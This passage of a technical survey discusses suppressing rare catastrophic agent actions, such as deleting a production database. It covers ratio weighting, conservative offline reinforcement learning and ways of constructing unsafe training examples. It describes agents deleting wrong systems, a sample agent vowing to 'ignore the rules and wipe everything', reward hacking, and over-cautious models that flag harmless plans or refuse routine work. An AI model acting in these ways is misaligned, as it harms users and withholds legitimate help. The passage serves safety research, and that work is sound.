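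Suppose a chunk has 50 tokens, and the agent and the weaker model assign the same probability to every token except the one that selects deletion. The product of the ratios is 0.000005, but the geometric mean is 0.000005^(1/50), or about 0.78, so the weaker model's example keeps most of its weight. If training made the deletion another thousand times less likely, the weight would still be 0.68.

The same weight applies to all 50 tokens, including harmless reasoning and the command's punctuation. The weight also fades so slowly that it does little to prevent the problem that led ROME's developers to adopt TOPR, in which large numbers of bad examples push probability onto useless tokens until the policy collapses. In ROME's training, the bad examples came from slightly outdated versions of the agent, so their ratios would rarely be this extreme. The finished agent solved 57.4 percent of the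 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but that score reflects the whole system rather than this rule alone.

### Is the ratio needed at all?

In PPO and GRPO, the importance ratio both weights each example and determines when clipping stops the gradient. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested these two roles separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game, making two updates per batch. Replacing the weight with 1 had almost no effect on stability, while removing clipping made training unstable. Results were similar for two related algorithms. Another algorithm, which doesn't divide advantages by the spread of the group's scores, remained stable for 300 steps without clipping.

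They then replaced both functions with a simple filter called LGPO. It discards a response if the average log-probability of its tokens is above −0.15 (a typical token probability of about 0.86) and gives every other response full weight. LGPO matched GRPO's results and cut training time by about 15 percent. Surprisingly, the harmful updates came from responses to which the model already assigned very high probability, including those with negative advantages.

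An unlikely trajectory from another source would usually pass this filter at full weight, but an edited version of the agent's own trajectory might not. Suppose a developer takes a 300-token trajectory from the agent and replaces one token with one that deletes the database, to which the agent gives a probability of one in a million. If the agent gives every other token a probability of 0.95, the average log-probability is about −0.10 and LGPO discards the example, whereas at 0.8 the average is about −0.27 and LGPO keeps it.

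Keeping it has the same risk as any penalty with a fixed weight. Zhang and colleagues tested models with at most 3 billion parameters on fairly fresh data, and they expect LGPO to do worse as the data become more off-policy. They recommend methods that limit the policy's KL divergence from a reference model in that situation.

A calculation for the disk-space example supports this advice. Cutting the deletion's probability from 0.000001 to 0.00000016 requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.000001, which the policy achieves by spreading the lost probability over the other actions in proportion to their existing probabilities. The gradient step on log p that made the same cut produced a KL divergence of about 0.024, or 24,000 times as much, mainly because the agent asked the user less often. A penalty on KL divergence would therefore discourage the side effects much more strongly than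 the suppression itself.

That calculation covers one context with four separate actions, and a language model's shared weights may not allow such a precise change. The penalty also has to be strong enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with one update per batch, GRPO with a weak KL penalty still collapsed after about 900 steps.

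## Can the penalties of conservative offline reinforcement learning be used for language-model agents?

Researchers in robotics and games have long trained agents on fixed records of past behaviour, without letting the agents try actions themselves. Such agents tend to overrate actions that aren't in the record. Conservative methods correct this by penalising unfamiliar actions, which could include a database deletion that an agent never samples. But the best-known penalty becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning when a developer applies it to a language model's own logits, and it raises the value of any catastrophic action that the developer adds to the record.

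### Learning values from a fixed record

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning from a dataset that some other policy collected once, with no further interaction. PPO and GRPO adjust the policy directly, but many offline methods first learn a Q-function. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

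Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. (If the next state is random, the last term is an average.) Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides on the recorded steps, and the agent then prefers actions with high Q-values.

The Bellman equation suits bad trajectories from other models in some respects. When a weaker model checks the disk usage and then deletes the database, GRPO penalises both steps. In the Bellman equation, the value of the check depends on the best action available next, not on the one the weaker model took. If cleaning the cache is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, the check is worth 0.99, even though the weaker model then deleted the database. The equation also needs no importance ratio, because it holds for a recorded action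 whichever model chose it.

The weakness is that the maximum is taken over every action, while the record corrects only the estimates for actions it contains. If the network overestimates an unrecorded action, the maximum selects that estimate and passes it back to earlier states. A network trained on a record in which deleting temporary folders earned a reward might assign an even higher value to deleting something larger. An agent that could act would try the larger deletion and learn from the result, but an offline agent can't. *ANCHOR* (2026) still describes this overvaluation as a key challenge for offline methods.

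### The conservative penalty

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the problem with a penalty on the Q-values, known as CQL. It lowers the values of actions drawn from a distribution μ and raises those of recorded actions:

α [Σ μ(a) Q(a) − Σ d(a) Q(a)].

Here d(a) is the fraction of recorded actions in this state that were a, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for α.

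The method chooses the μ that makes the first sum largest, so the penalty falls on whichever actions currently look best. It adds a bonus for entropy, −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), which keeps μ from settling on a single action. The best choice is then the softmax of the Q-values, μ(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)), and substituting it gives

α [log Σ exp(Q(a)) − Σ d(a) Q(a)].

The derivative with respect to Q(a) is α(μ(a) − d(a)). A training step therefore lowers each action's value in proportion to its softmax share and raises it in proportion to its share of the data.

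Suppose a Q-network wrongly assigns deleting the database the highest value of the four disk-space actions. The table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone, with α = 1 and invented values.

| Action | Share of data | Value before | Softmax share | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a cache | 90% | 1.00 | 21.3% | 1.69 |
| Ask the user | 9% | 0.00 | 7.8% | 0.01 |
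| Delete a temporary folder | 1% | 0.50 | 12.9% | 0.38 |
| Delete the production database | 0% | 2.00 | 57.9% | 1.42 |

After one step, the agent prefers cleaning the cache. The Bellman part of the loss keeps the values of the three recorded actions close to what their rewards support. It has no term for the deletion, so the deletion's value keeps falling.

Kumar and colleagues' method often got two to five times the return of earlier methods on benchmarks of simulated robots and video games. Trained on only 1 percent of the recorded Q*bert play, their agent scored about 14,000 points, and the better of two other methods scored 384.

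CQL's main guarantee is that it does not overestimate the policy's average value if α is large enough. The guarantee does not cover each action separately, and an error in the value of a rare catastrophic action barely changes the average. If the policy deletes the database once in a million attempts, overestimating the value of deletion by 100 points raises the average by only 0.0001.

### Why the penalty becomes fine-tuning

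For a single recorded action a, the bracket in the penalty is log Σ exp(Q(b)) − Q(a). This equals −log μ(a), the cross-entropy loss used in supervised fine-tuning, with Q-values in place of logits. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) points out this equivalence for tokens. The penalty takes little extra compute at the token level, because a language model already computes a softmax over its vocabulary, but summing over all possible tool calls would be infeasible. *QLASS* (2025) raises a related objection to ordinary Q-learning for language agents, whose possible outputs are unbounded, whereas an Atari game has 18 actions.

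A developer might therefore skip the Q-function and apply the penalty to the agent's own logits, using a record of safe trajectories, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on that record. This hardly lowers the probability of a one-in-a-million deletion, because the downward push on an action's logit equals the action's softmax share. That share is only one in a million here, compared with 0.579 for the overrated deletion in the table.

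The penalty works well on a Q-network because the network makes large mistakes. The penalty has little to correct in a language model that already gives the deletion almost no probability.

### Unfamiliar actions and dangerous ones

CQL doesn't distinguish between harmful and merely unfamiliar actions. If the record contains no example of moving old logs to another disk, and the network gives that action the same value as the database deletion, CQL lowers both values by the same amount. It also lowers the value of rare safe actions. In the table, deleting a temporary folder loses value because it makes up only 1 percent of the data. An agent trained this way may avoid sensible solutions that nobody recorded. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) treats excessive pessimism as a fault of earlier conservative methods and reduces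 it by passing rewards back over several recorded steps at once.

The opposite problem arises when the developer writes a deletion and adds it to the record with a reward of −100. The deletion is now familiar, so the penalty raises its value. For a one-step task with a separate value for each action, setting the derivative of the full loss to zero gives

Q(a) = r(a) + α (1 − μ(a)/d(a)).

When the deletion's softmax share μ(a) is close to zero, its learned value is r(a) + α. With α = 5, this is −95 instead of −100. Only the recorded reward makes the deletion unattractive, and the penalty makes it less so.

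An error of five points hardly matters when the reward is −100, but it could matter when the reward is −5. Unlike GRPO, this loss does not normalise rewards within a group, so a developer can avoid this problem by making the recorded penalty much larger than α.

### CHAI and ILQL

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) used CQL in *CHAI* to train a seller that negotiates prices in text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on recorded negotiations over Craigslist advertisements. A separate small network learned Q-values, with a reward for a high sale price and a penalty when a negotiation ended in rejection. At each turn, GPT-2 proposed five replies, which the software combined with five sampled prices. The software then picked one combination at random, with higher probability for those with higher Q-values.

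Against five simulated buyers, the CQL version closed 88.7 percent of deals, and GPT-2 alone closed 32.9 percent. Two versions with other safeguards against overvaluation closed 81.9 and 79.8 percent, and average revenue was nearly the same for all three. Most of the gain therefore came from scoring several candidate replies, which Verma and colleagues also conclude.

Scoring candidates doesn't change how often the language model proposes a catastrophic action. If a coding agent proposes a deletion once in a million samples, about five in a million sets of five candidates will contain one. A good Q-function would rank nearly all of these deletions below the alternatives, but with one that overrated deletion, the agent would choose them, making deletions up to five times more frequent than with a single sample.

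Snell and colleagues' method, ILQL, instead learns a value for each token. It combines a fine-tuned language model π_b with a Q-function and a function V that estimates the value of the current state:

π(a) ∝ π_b(a) exp(β (Q(a) − V)).

Here β sets how strongly the values change the model's probabilities. If β(Q(a) − V) is −7, the token becomes about 1,100 times less likely before the probabilities are rescaled, without any update to the language model's weights. If an error in the learned values made it +5 instead, the token would become about 148 times more likely, and the expected number of deletions in ten million uses would rise from 10 to roughly 1,500. Snell and colleagues added a small CQL term to guard against such errors, because the language model gives some probability even to tokens whose learned values are unreliable.

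Another experiment with ILQL tested whether bad examples help. In a dataset of 4 million Reddit comments, toxic comments received a reward of −10, moderately toxic ones −5 and the rest 0. GPT-2 averaged −3.51 when fine-tuned on all the comments and −0.74 when fine-tuned on only the non-toxic ones. ILQL, which kept the toxic comments and their negative rewards, scored 0.0. A simpler method that also learned values from the toxic comments but did not repeatedly improve the policy scored the same.

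This is good evidence that labelled bad examples can teach more than removing them does. But toxicity was common in both the data and the fine-tuned model's output, and a score of 0.0 on a test sample can't rule out a rate of one in a million. A developer who adds written deletions to the data should also leave them out of π_b's training set. ILQL fine-tunes π_b on the recorded text, so π_b would otherwise learn to imitate the deletions while the Q-function learned to avoid them.

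Plain CQL did worse than ILQL on a task that required asking informative questions about an image without getting yes-or-no answers. It scored −7.32, compared with −5.57 for ILQL and −7.48 for fine-tuning on the best dialogues, and it was much more sensitive to its settings.

### Later value methods for language agents

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) note in *Q-SFT* that Q-learning often performs worse than supervised fine-tuning on language tasks. They suggest this is because regression towards constantly changing targets is unstable in large networks, and because a newly added value layer discards the probabilities the model learned in pretraining. Their method trains the existing token probabilities to act as conservative estimates of Q-values.

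On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model scored 0.63 with Q-SFT, 0.57 with an earlier value-based method and 0.55 with supervised fine-tuning. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Q-SFT beat ILQL on all six task types, and supervised fine-tuning beat ILQL on four.

Q-SFT is less suitable for catastrophes. For each recorded token, its loss weights that token by its estimated value and spreads the remaining weight evenly over the other tokens. If a deletion has a value of zero, the downward push on its logit is again only p, while the other tokens move towards equal probability. The theory also assumes total rewards of at most 1. To fit a reward of −100 for deletion into a scale from 0 to 1, a developer would have to score success at 1 and asking the user at 0.99, which leaves little difference between finishing the task and not finishing it.

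Other researchers have used CQL to control a language model from outside, where there are few actions to choose from. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Feng and Tan, 2022) used it to choose the examples in GPT-2's prompt, which improved results on new tasks by 5.8 percent on average. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) trains a network with 11 actions to decide which documents to retrieve for a healthcare decision.

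The closest case to a catastrophic action is running out of budget in *SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which trained a small network to send each question in a conversation to either a cheap model with 8 billion parameters or an expensive one with 70 billion. If the budget ran out, the conversation ended with a reward of −5. The researchers replayed logged conversations under five hypothetical budgets, which gave them 2.38 million steps, many showing how a budget runs out.

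| Method | Conversations that ran out of budget | Use of the expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the data | 31.8% | 47.6% |
| CQL | 24.3% | 39.3% |
| CQL with a strong extra cost penalty | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Simple budget rule | 0.1% | 57.4% |

CQL reduced the failures by only about a quarter. Subtracting an extra penalty from the expensive model's value at the time of use nearly eliminated them, but the network then almost stopped using that model. A hand-written rule that checked the remaining budget was just as safe and still used the expensive model more than half the time.

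The SeqRoute paper attributes CQL's caution to the rarity of expensive choices in low-budget states. But its appendix reports that each choice makes up half the dataset by design, and that choices that exhaust the budget are recorded with a reward of −5. That penalty is a more likely cause of the caution than rarity.

The conservative term, with α = 5, may even have weakened what the agent learned about avoiding budget exhaustion. Suppose that at a final decision both choices are equally common in the data, the cheap model earns 0.5, and the expensive one exhausts the budget. The true values differ by 5.5 points, but the formula for the learned values shrinks that gap to about 1. The cheap model still has the higher learned value, but a small error in the network could now reverse the order.

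### Pessimism without a value function

Most reinforcement learning for language models now does without Q-functions, but pessimism can also come from the policy's loss. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, studied methods that train on responses from an outdated copy of the model, π_old, without importance ratios. For each response with advantage A, these methods minimise

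(β log(π/π_old) − A)².

The loss sets a target change in log-probability for every response. If A = −0.7 and β = 0.1, the target is a decrease of 7, which would make the response about 1,100 times less likely.

The targets for different responses may conflict, because the probabilities must add up to one. Sakhi and colleagues show that the compromise depends on the baseline used to compute the advantages. If the baseline meets one condition, the best responses gain much less probability than their advantages alone would give them, which is the pessimism in the paper's title. With other baselines, the policy can concentrate on a few high-scoring samples and collapse. Adding β to the usual group-centred advantage guarantees the pessimistic case.

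They tested this on Qwen3-8B with mathematics problems and responses that were 32 to 256 updates old. Their version stayed stable, while an existing method, OAPL, became unstable when β was small or the data were very old.

This pessimism limits how strongly the model can come to favor good responses it has seen. It adds no penalty for a bad response the model has never produced, because the theory covers only responses sampled from π_old, which will rarely include a one-in-a-million deletion.

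A more conservative policy isn't always safer in later training, either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each version against an imperfect learned reward and measured reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in real performance. Their measure was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. The evidence is weak, because there were only three conditions and the measurements barely showed the loss of output variety that the paper offers as the cause.

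### What a policy-side penalty would need

Kumar and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to maximising reward on the recorded data minus a penalty on the policy itself:

Σ π(a) (π(a)/d(a) − 1).

This penalty grows quickly when the policy gives an action much more probability than the data do. Suppose a developer replaces d with a reference distribution that matches the agent on ordinary actions but gives the database deletion a probability of one in a billion. At the agent's current rate of one in a million, a penalty weight of 1 would produce a push of about 0.002 on the deletion's logit, compared with 0.000001 from unlikelihood and about 0.000007 from a KL penalty towards the same reference. The push shrinks as the policy approaches the reference. The penalty also resists changes to the probabilities of cleaning, asking and routine deletions.

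A policy-side counterpart is therefore possible in theory, but the developer has to choose its reference probability for the deletion. A dataset can't supply one, because if the deletion never appears in the data, d(a) is zero and the penalty is infinite. The developer also has to write out the deletion and compute its term in the penalty directly, since an estimate from the agent's own samples would almost always miss it.

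The squared loss that Sakhi and colleagues studied is a simpler option. The developer could add a written deletion with a target of −7 and train on it in the same batch as the agent's ordinary responses, whose targets would be near zero. The push against the deletion would start at nearly full strength and stop at the target, unlike the push from minimising log p. The developer would have to set the deletion's target separately, because including its score in the group average would distort the other targets. In a group with three successful responses that each score 1, a deletion scored at −100 would give each success an advantage of about 25, and with β = 0.1 the loss would push each success's log-probability up by about 250.

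Both versions protect only the behaviour that the reference or the ordinary responses cover. Since a language model uses the same weights for all its outputs, lowering the probability of a written deletion could also affect deletions that users want. The batch would therefore also need examples of wanted deletions, in contexts similar enough to the dangerous one to keep their probabilities from changing much.

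## Where do examples of catastrophic actions come from?

All of these methods need a written example of a catastrophic action, such as a deletion. A developer can collect a real failure, take one from another model, rewrite a safe trajectory to include one, train a model to make mistakes, or simulate a whole scenario. These sources differ mainly in how close the example is to something the trained agent might do itself. Much of the public data was built not to train agents but to train guard models, which are separate models that judge whether an agent's plan or trajectory is safe.

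### How close an example can be

An example of a one-in-a-million action must include at least one choice the agent is very unlikely to make, so it cannot look entirely like the agent's own behaviour. The rest of the trajectory can be close to the agent's own text or far from it.

Suppose a trajectory has 300 tokens, and the agent gives the token that selects the production database a probability of one in a million. That token lowers the trajectory's log-probability by 13.8. The other 299 tokens lower it by about 67 if the agent wrote them and gives them a typical probability of 0.8, or by about 207 if another model wrote them and the agent gives them a typical probability of 0.5. The difference of 140 is about ten times the database token's contribution, so most of what makes the other model's trajectory unlikely is unrelated to the database. A loss on the whole trajectory also trains the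 agent on those unrelated differences, and mixing trajectories from different sources can let it learn shortcuts.

### Failures that agents really commit

A red team tries to make a system fail before its users do. Red-teaming the agent being trained gives the examples closest to the agent's own behavior, because its own policy generated every token. The team doesn't have to wait for a one-in-a-million event, since it can change the context, for instance by giving directories misleading names or making edits while the agent works. However, this takes human effort, and the context may be too contrived to occur in normal use. Contrived contexts aren't a problem with incidents in real use, such as the one in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the wrong virtual machines.

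In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected failures of agents that plan household tasks by running several agents on two existing sets of simulated tasks and examining their plans for hazards. People would probably not have invented some of these failures. For example, agents took food out of the refrigerator and left the door open, because their plans omitted a step that humans take for granted. The failures became seeds for a benchmark of 2,027 hazardous tasks, which the researchers used for testing.

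Weaker models fail more often, so collecting their failures takes fewer samples. In one of the simulators, GPT-3.5 produced unsafe plans for 24.4 percent of tasks and GPT-4 for 16.3 percent with the same prompting method. Developers can also combine examples from many models. One set of preference pairs, built with the tool emulator ToolEmu, draws on 27 models.

A weaker model's trajectory is usually coherent, because one model wrote all of it, but it may go wrong for a reason that doesn't apply to the trained agent. For example, a weak model might delete the production database because it misread a directory listing, whereas a stronger agent might read the listing correctly and delete the database because it trusted the name `db_old_copy`. Penalising the first mistake may do little to prevent the second.

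When another model has failed, the situation it was in can be more useful than its trajectory, because the developer can put the agent being trained in a copy of that situation. In the earlier example, the agent deletes `db_old_copy` with probability 0.2 on the customer's server. Twenty attempts on a copy of that server would include at least one deletion about 99 percent of the time, and ordinary reinforcement learning could then penalise the deletion without any written example.

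### Safe trajectories rewritten into unsafe ones

If the agent never fails in any situation the developer can build, the developer can take a safe trajectory and make it unsafe. Huang, Ding and colleagues did this for their training method, Safe-Align, which uses pairs of safe and unsafe action sequences. They took household tasks with known correct action sequences from a public dataset, removed unsuitable tasks and used the correct sequences as the safe half of each pair. They then gave a language model each safe sequence with an adversarial prompt to write an unsafe version. Software checked that the unsafe version could still execute. People then reviewed the results, and any sequence that was too short or contained no hazard was generated again.

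This produced 1,809 pairs of plans, and Safe-Align trained the planning agent itself on them. The plans in each pair start with the same few actions, and the loss, a variant of DPO, gives those actions less weight. On the hazard benchmark, 78.6 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's plans were safe after supervised fine-tuning, 82.0 percent after ordinary DPO and 86.4 percent after Safe-Align. Safe-Align hardly changed the success rate on ordinary tasks, which went from 73.4 to 72.9 percent. Plans from the model trained with ordinary DPO overlapped less with the reference plans than those from Safe-Align.

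The safe sequences came from a dataset, not the planner, but the researchers had already fine-tuned the planner on sequences from that dataset, which reduced the mismatch. Every agent they initially tested produced unsafe plans in more than a tenth of tasks, so the result is encouraging for frequent mistakes but provides little evidence about very rare ones.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, rewrote plans on a larger scale with a system called AuraGen. A language model first reads a description of an environment and its tools, then writes a user request and a harmless plan. The system picks a category of risk and one of four ways to insert it. For the agent with the full disk, these could produce the following plans:

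- **One changed action:** The agent deletes the production volume instead of the cache.
- **Several changed actions in a row:** The agent switches off backups and then deletes the volume.
- **A new ending:** The agent abandons the disk and starts copying customer records elsewhere.
- **A detour:** The agent deletes the volume, then returns to the original last step and reports the free space.

The version with one changed action most resembles an accident a competent agent might cause, because the rest of the plan stays the same. The version with the new ending resembles one much less, since an agent trying to free disk space has little reason to copy customer records.

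Changing a step in the middle of a plan can make later steps impossible. For example, if step three now deletes the database, step four can't query it. AuraGen therefore has another model score each plan from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the later steps still follow. A filter then uses the scores to decide which plans to keep. The researchers generated about 20,000 samples to train Safiron, a guard model that reads a plan before the agent carries it out.

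Filtering the examples helped when a trained classifier did it, but not when the filter was a fixed score cutoff. Without a filter, Safiron named the correct type of risk in 55.6 percent of the risky plans it detected. Requiring every score to be above 2 lowered this to 54.1 percent, probably because the rule discarded useful examples. A small classifier trained on human decisions to keep or discard plans raised it to 60.2 percent. The researchers collected those decisions while building their test set, Pre-Exec Bench, so the classifier may have had a slight advantage on it.

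Pre-Exec Bench, which is not itself training data, contains 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans written by eight open models. All three expert reviewers had to approve each example.

### Models trained to make mistakes

A developer can also teach a model to produce bad examples. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models write a trace of labelled reasoning steps, such as checking the image, judging the user's intent and deciding whether to refuse. The paper calls these steps virtual tools, but they are only text and do not act on any outside system.

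The researchers built the pairs in four stages:

1. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a good trace and answer for each question.
2. Gemini then damaged some of the good traces with one of five randomly chosen errors, such as leaving out a necessary step or inventing a fact. This gave 3,000 flawed traces.
3. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on the flawed traces.
4. The fine-tuned model, called the perturbation model, read each question and wrote its own flawed trace, which became the rejected half of a pair.

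The question-answering models themselves were trained on the resulting 18,654 pairs. After supervised fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter model got the top safety rating for 65.9 percent of its answers, averaged over five benchmarks. Training on the pairs raised this to 70.8 percent. Helpfulness improved more, from 50.4 to 58.0 percent.

Xu, He and colleagues call the rejected traces "on-distribution", which is partly justified. The perturbation model and the smaller of the two trained models started from the same weights, so their wording is probably similar. But the trained model had learned from good traces and the perturbation model from damaged ones, so its errors still reflect the types the researchers chose. The procedure also doesn't check that a sampled trace is worse than the good one. A model trained to make mistakes can still produce a correct trace, and training on that pair would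 then penalise good behaviour.

The idea could work better for a coding agent than for these written steps. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the agent on a few hundred written examples of deletions and let the copy work on disposable servers. The copy would delete things often, most of its text would still resemble the agent's own, and the developer could see what each deletion did. The SaFeR-ToolKit experiments do not test this, because their tools have no effects to observe.

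### Scenarios simulated from a list of risks

The most scalable method is to invent everything, including the user, the tools and their outputs. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, starts with a taxonomy of 8 sources of risk, 14 ways for an agent to fail and 10 kinds of harm, which gives 1,120 possible combinations. The agent that deletes `db_old_copy` would fall under misleading information in the environment, action without confirmation and damage to a system.

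For each trajectory, the software samples one entry from each list, sets whether the agent will handle the risk safely, and selects tools from a library of about 10,000. A planning model then writes the task and its steps and specifies exactly where the risk appears. Other models write the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses. When the risk appears, the simulated agent either notices it or carries on, as the plan requires.

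Fixed rules first remove generated trajectories with missing turns, unknown tools or arguments that software can't parse. A language model then checks that each remaining trajectory matches its planned risk and that the harm either happens or follows from a traceable path. About 52 percent of the generated trajectories passed these checks. The dataset has more than 100,000 trajectories for training guard models.

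*JANUS* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. A manager model assigns one model to write the instruction, another to specify the tools and a third to write the criterion for judging the result. If the danger comes from the environment, a further model chooses how to place it in a tool's output or a file. The pipeline simulates the trajectory without running real tools, and a reviewer model keeps only trajectories that match the intended risk.

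Simulation covers far more situations than a red team could, but it produces the examples that least resemble what the trained agent would do or see. The simulated agent makes its mistake because the plan requires it. Tool outputs don't come from a real server, so they may contain hints or omissions that the agent would never encounter. *AgentDoG*'s taxonomy is also weighted towards attacks, such as malicious instructions hidden in web pages, and only a few of its categories cover accidental deletions.

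### Reusing guard data to train the agent

| Dataset | Who writes the unsafe action | Size | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Align | A language model rewriting a safe plan | 1,809 pairs | The household planner itself |
| SaFeR-ToolKit | A model trained to make mistakes | 18,654 pairs | The question-answering model itself |
| AuraGen | A language model changing a harmless plan | About 20,000 plans | A guard model |
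| *AgentDoG* | Models following a planned failure | More than 100,000 trajectories | Guard models |

A guard model takes a trajectory as input and learns to output a label, so the training loss applies only to the label. If the trajectory has clumsy reasoning or unfamiliar tool names, the guard learns to judge trajectories like that, which may make it more robust. When a developer trains an agent on the same trajectory, the loss applies to the trajectory's own tokens, so the agent learns to produce or avoid the clumsy reasoning and unfamiliar tool names. Before reusing guard data to train an agent, the developer has to rewrite it with the agent's own instructions, tools and format, and find the step where each unsafe trajectory goes wrong.

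The ratio of harmful to harmless examples also needs to change. Safiron worked best with about four harmful plans for every harmless one, because a guard trained mostly on harmless plans tends to approve everything. An agent trained on that mixture would encounter danger far more often in training than in real use, and might refuse routine work.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) tried such a conversion. Its pipeline generated 32,787 pairs of trajectories, and a guard model checked whether the agent in each safe trajectory handled the danger properly. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate the 28,705 safe trajectories that passed, together with 50,000 ordinary examples of tool use. They did not use the unsafe trajectories as negative examples, so this training does almost nothing to directly lower the probability of an action that is already rare.

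The agent became safer but much less useful. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, its harm score fell from 57.5 to 20.3 percent. Its success on ordinary tasks fell from 77.2 to 42.5 percent in one test environment and from 49.4 to 6.1 percent in another. Training on the ordinary examples alone lowered these rates to 36.1 and 25.0 percent, so the safety data cannot explain the loss in the first environment, but it probably caused most of the further drop in the second.

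### Checking a constructed example

Whatever its source, an example needs four checks before it can train an agent.

**The call would execute.** A command with valid syntax can still do nothing if the volume it names doesn't exist or the agent lacks permission. Training against such a command mostly teaches the agent to avoid invalid calls. The surest check is to run the command on a disposable copy of the server. Safe-Align's executability check comes closest to this, whereas AuraGen's plans and AgentDoG's simulated tools never run.

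**The harm follows from the call.** The developer should compare the server before and after the command to see whether the database is gone and whether a usable backup remains. *AgentDoG* requires only a traceable path to harm. The MobileGrail dataset labels a trajectory unsafe only if the harm occurs, and records which step caused it. A language model's opinion is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Huang, Ding and colleagues found such judgements unreliable for household plans and wrote fixed rules that check each action and the final state of the house.

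**Examples should use contexts the agent could reach.** Training on a deletion on a server that no user would have, after steps the agent would never take, changes behaviour in a situation that won't arise. The developer can avoid this by taking the start of the trajectory from one of the agent's own rollouts and changing only the last action. *StepGuard* (2026) builds its guard data similarly, with safe and unsafe branches that share the same steps up to the risky point, although a generator writes those steps.

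**The label should depend on the action, not the tone.** If every rejected trajectory sounds reckless and every chosen one sounds careful, the agent can learn the tone and ignore the action. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) addresses this for guard models by pairing each risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface wording. MobileGrail likewise pairs an unsafe trajectory with a matched harmless one. A simple test is to remove all the prose and show a reviewer only the tool calls and the server state. The reviewer should still be able to tell which trajectory is unsafe.

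Results on Pre-Exec Bench show how hard it is to tell whether a model labels a plan risky because it is dangerous or because it shows signs of having been altered. GPT-5 detected 99 percent of the risky plans but classified only 42.5 percent of all plans correctly, which implies that it flagged about 95 percent of the harmless ones. Huang, Hua and colleagues attribute its errors to excessive caution. Safiron classified about 95 percent of all plans correctly, but it had trained on plans altered in the same four ways as those in the test, so it may also have learned to recognise the alterations. An agent trained on such plans would need to learn what makes them dangerous.

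### A bad pair and a good pair

The table applies the checks to the disk-space example, with invented commands.

| | Bad pair | Good pair |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The user asks for more disk space. Nothing describes the server. | The agent's own rollout on a test server. The cache is empty, and the largest directory is `db_old_copy`, where a file changed a minute ago. |
| Rejected response | The agent announces that it will ignore the rules and wipe everything, then calls `destroy_all()`. | `delete_directory(path="/srv/db_old_copy")` |
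| Chosen response | The agent apologises and refuses to help. | `list_open_files(path="/srv/db_old_copy")` |
| Result on a disposable copy | The rejected command doesn't exist, so nothing happens. | The rejected call destroys the live database. The chosen call shows that the database is using the directory. |

The bad pair fails every check and trains the agent to refuse a harmless request. In the good pair, both responses begin with the same reasoning, which the agent generated, and differ only in the action that follows. The chosen response also moves the task forward, because the agent now knows it must look for space elsewhere.

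On its own, even the good pair could teach the agent to avoid `delete_directory` altogether. The developer should add a matching pair in which no process is using the directory, a tested backup exists and the user has asked by name for that directory to be deleted. In that pair, deleting the directory is the chosen response and asking for permission again is the rejected one. *StepGuard* includes a similar safeguard, a harmless trajectory that uses the same tool.

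The two responses in each of these pairs are so similar that training on them could cause likelihood displacement. The developer therefore has to check during training that the agent is becoming more likely to inspect the directory, and that it still deletes the directory in the twin.

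## Does the agent learn to avoid the action or to recognise foreign text?

If the bad trajectories in a training set come from other models and the good ones from the agent, the two groups differ in wording, length and formatting as well as in whether they end in a dangerous action. The agent can lower the training loss by learning either kind of difference. If it learns only the stylistic differences, it may still delete a database when its own reasoning leads to that action.

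### Two differences in every pair

Suppose a weaker model wrote every rejected trajectory for the full-disk task. Each one opens with "Certainly!", numbers its steps, explains every command at length and then deletes the production database. The agent wrote the chosen trajectories, which use short notes and end by cleaning a cache. Preference training widens the gap in likelihood between the two sets, and it can do this by making deletions less likely or by making numbered steps less likely.

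A simple model shows how much more the agent can learn about foreign wording than about danger. Suppose training lowers a trajectory's log-probability by aD + bS, where D measures its danger, S measures how foreign its wording is, and the weights a and b start at zero. The chosen trajectory has D = S = 0. The rejected one has D = 1 and S = 10, because the danger is in one token and the foreign wording is spread over hundreds. Each gradient step raises a in proportion to D and b in proportion to S, so b is always ten times as large as a. When the rejected trajectory's log-probability has fallen by 60, the wording accounts for 59.4 of that and the danger for 0.6.

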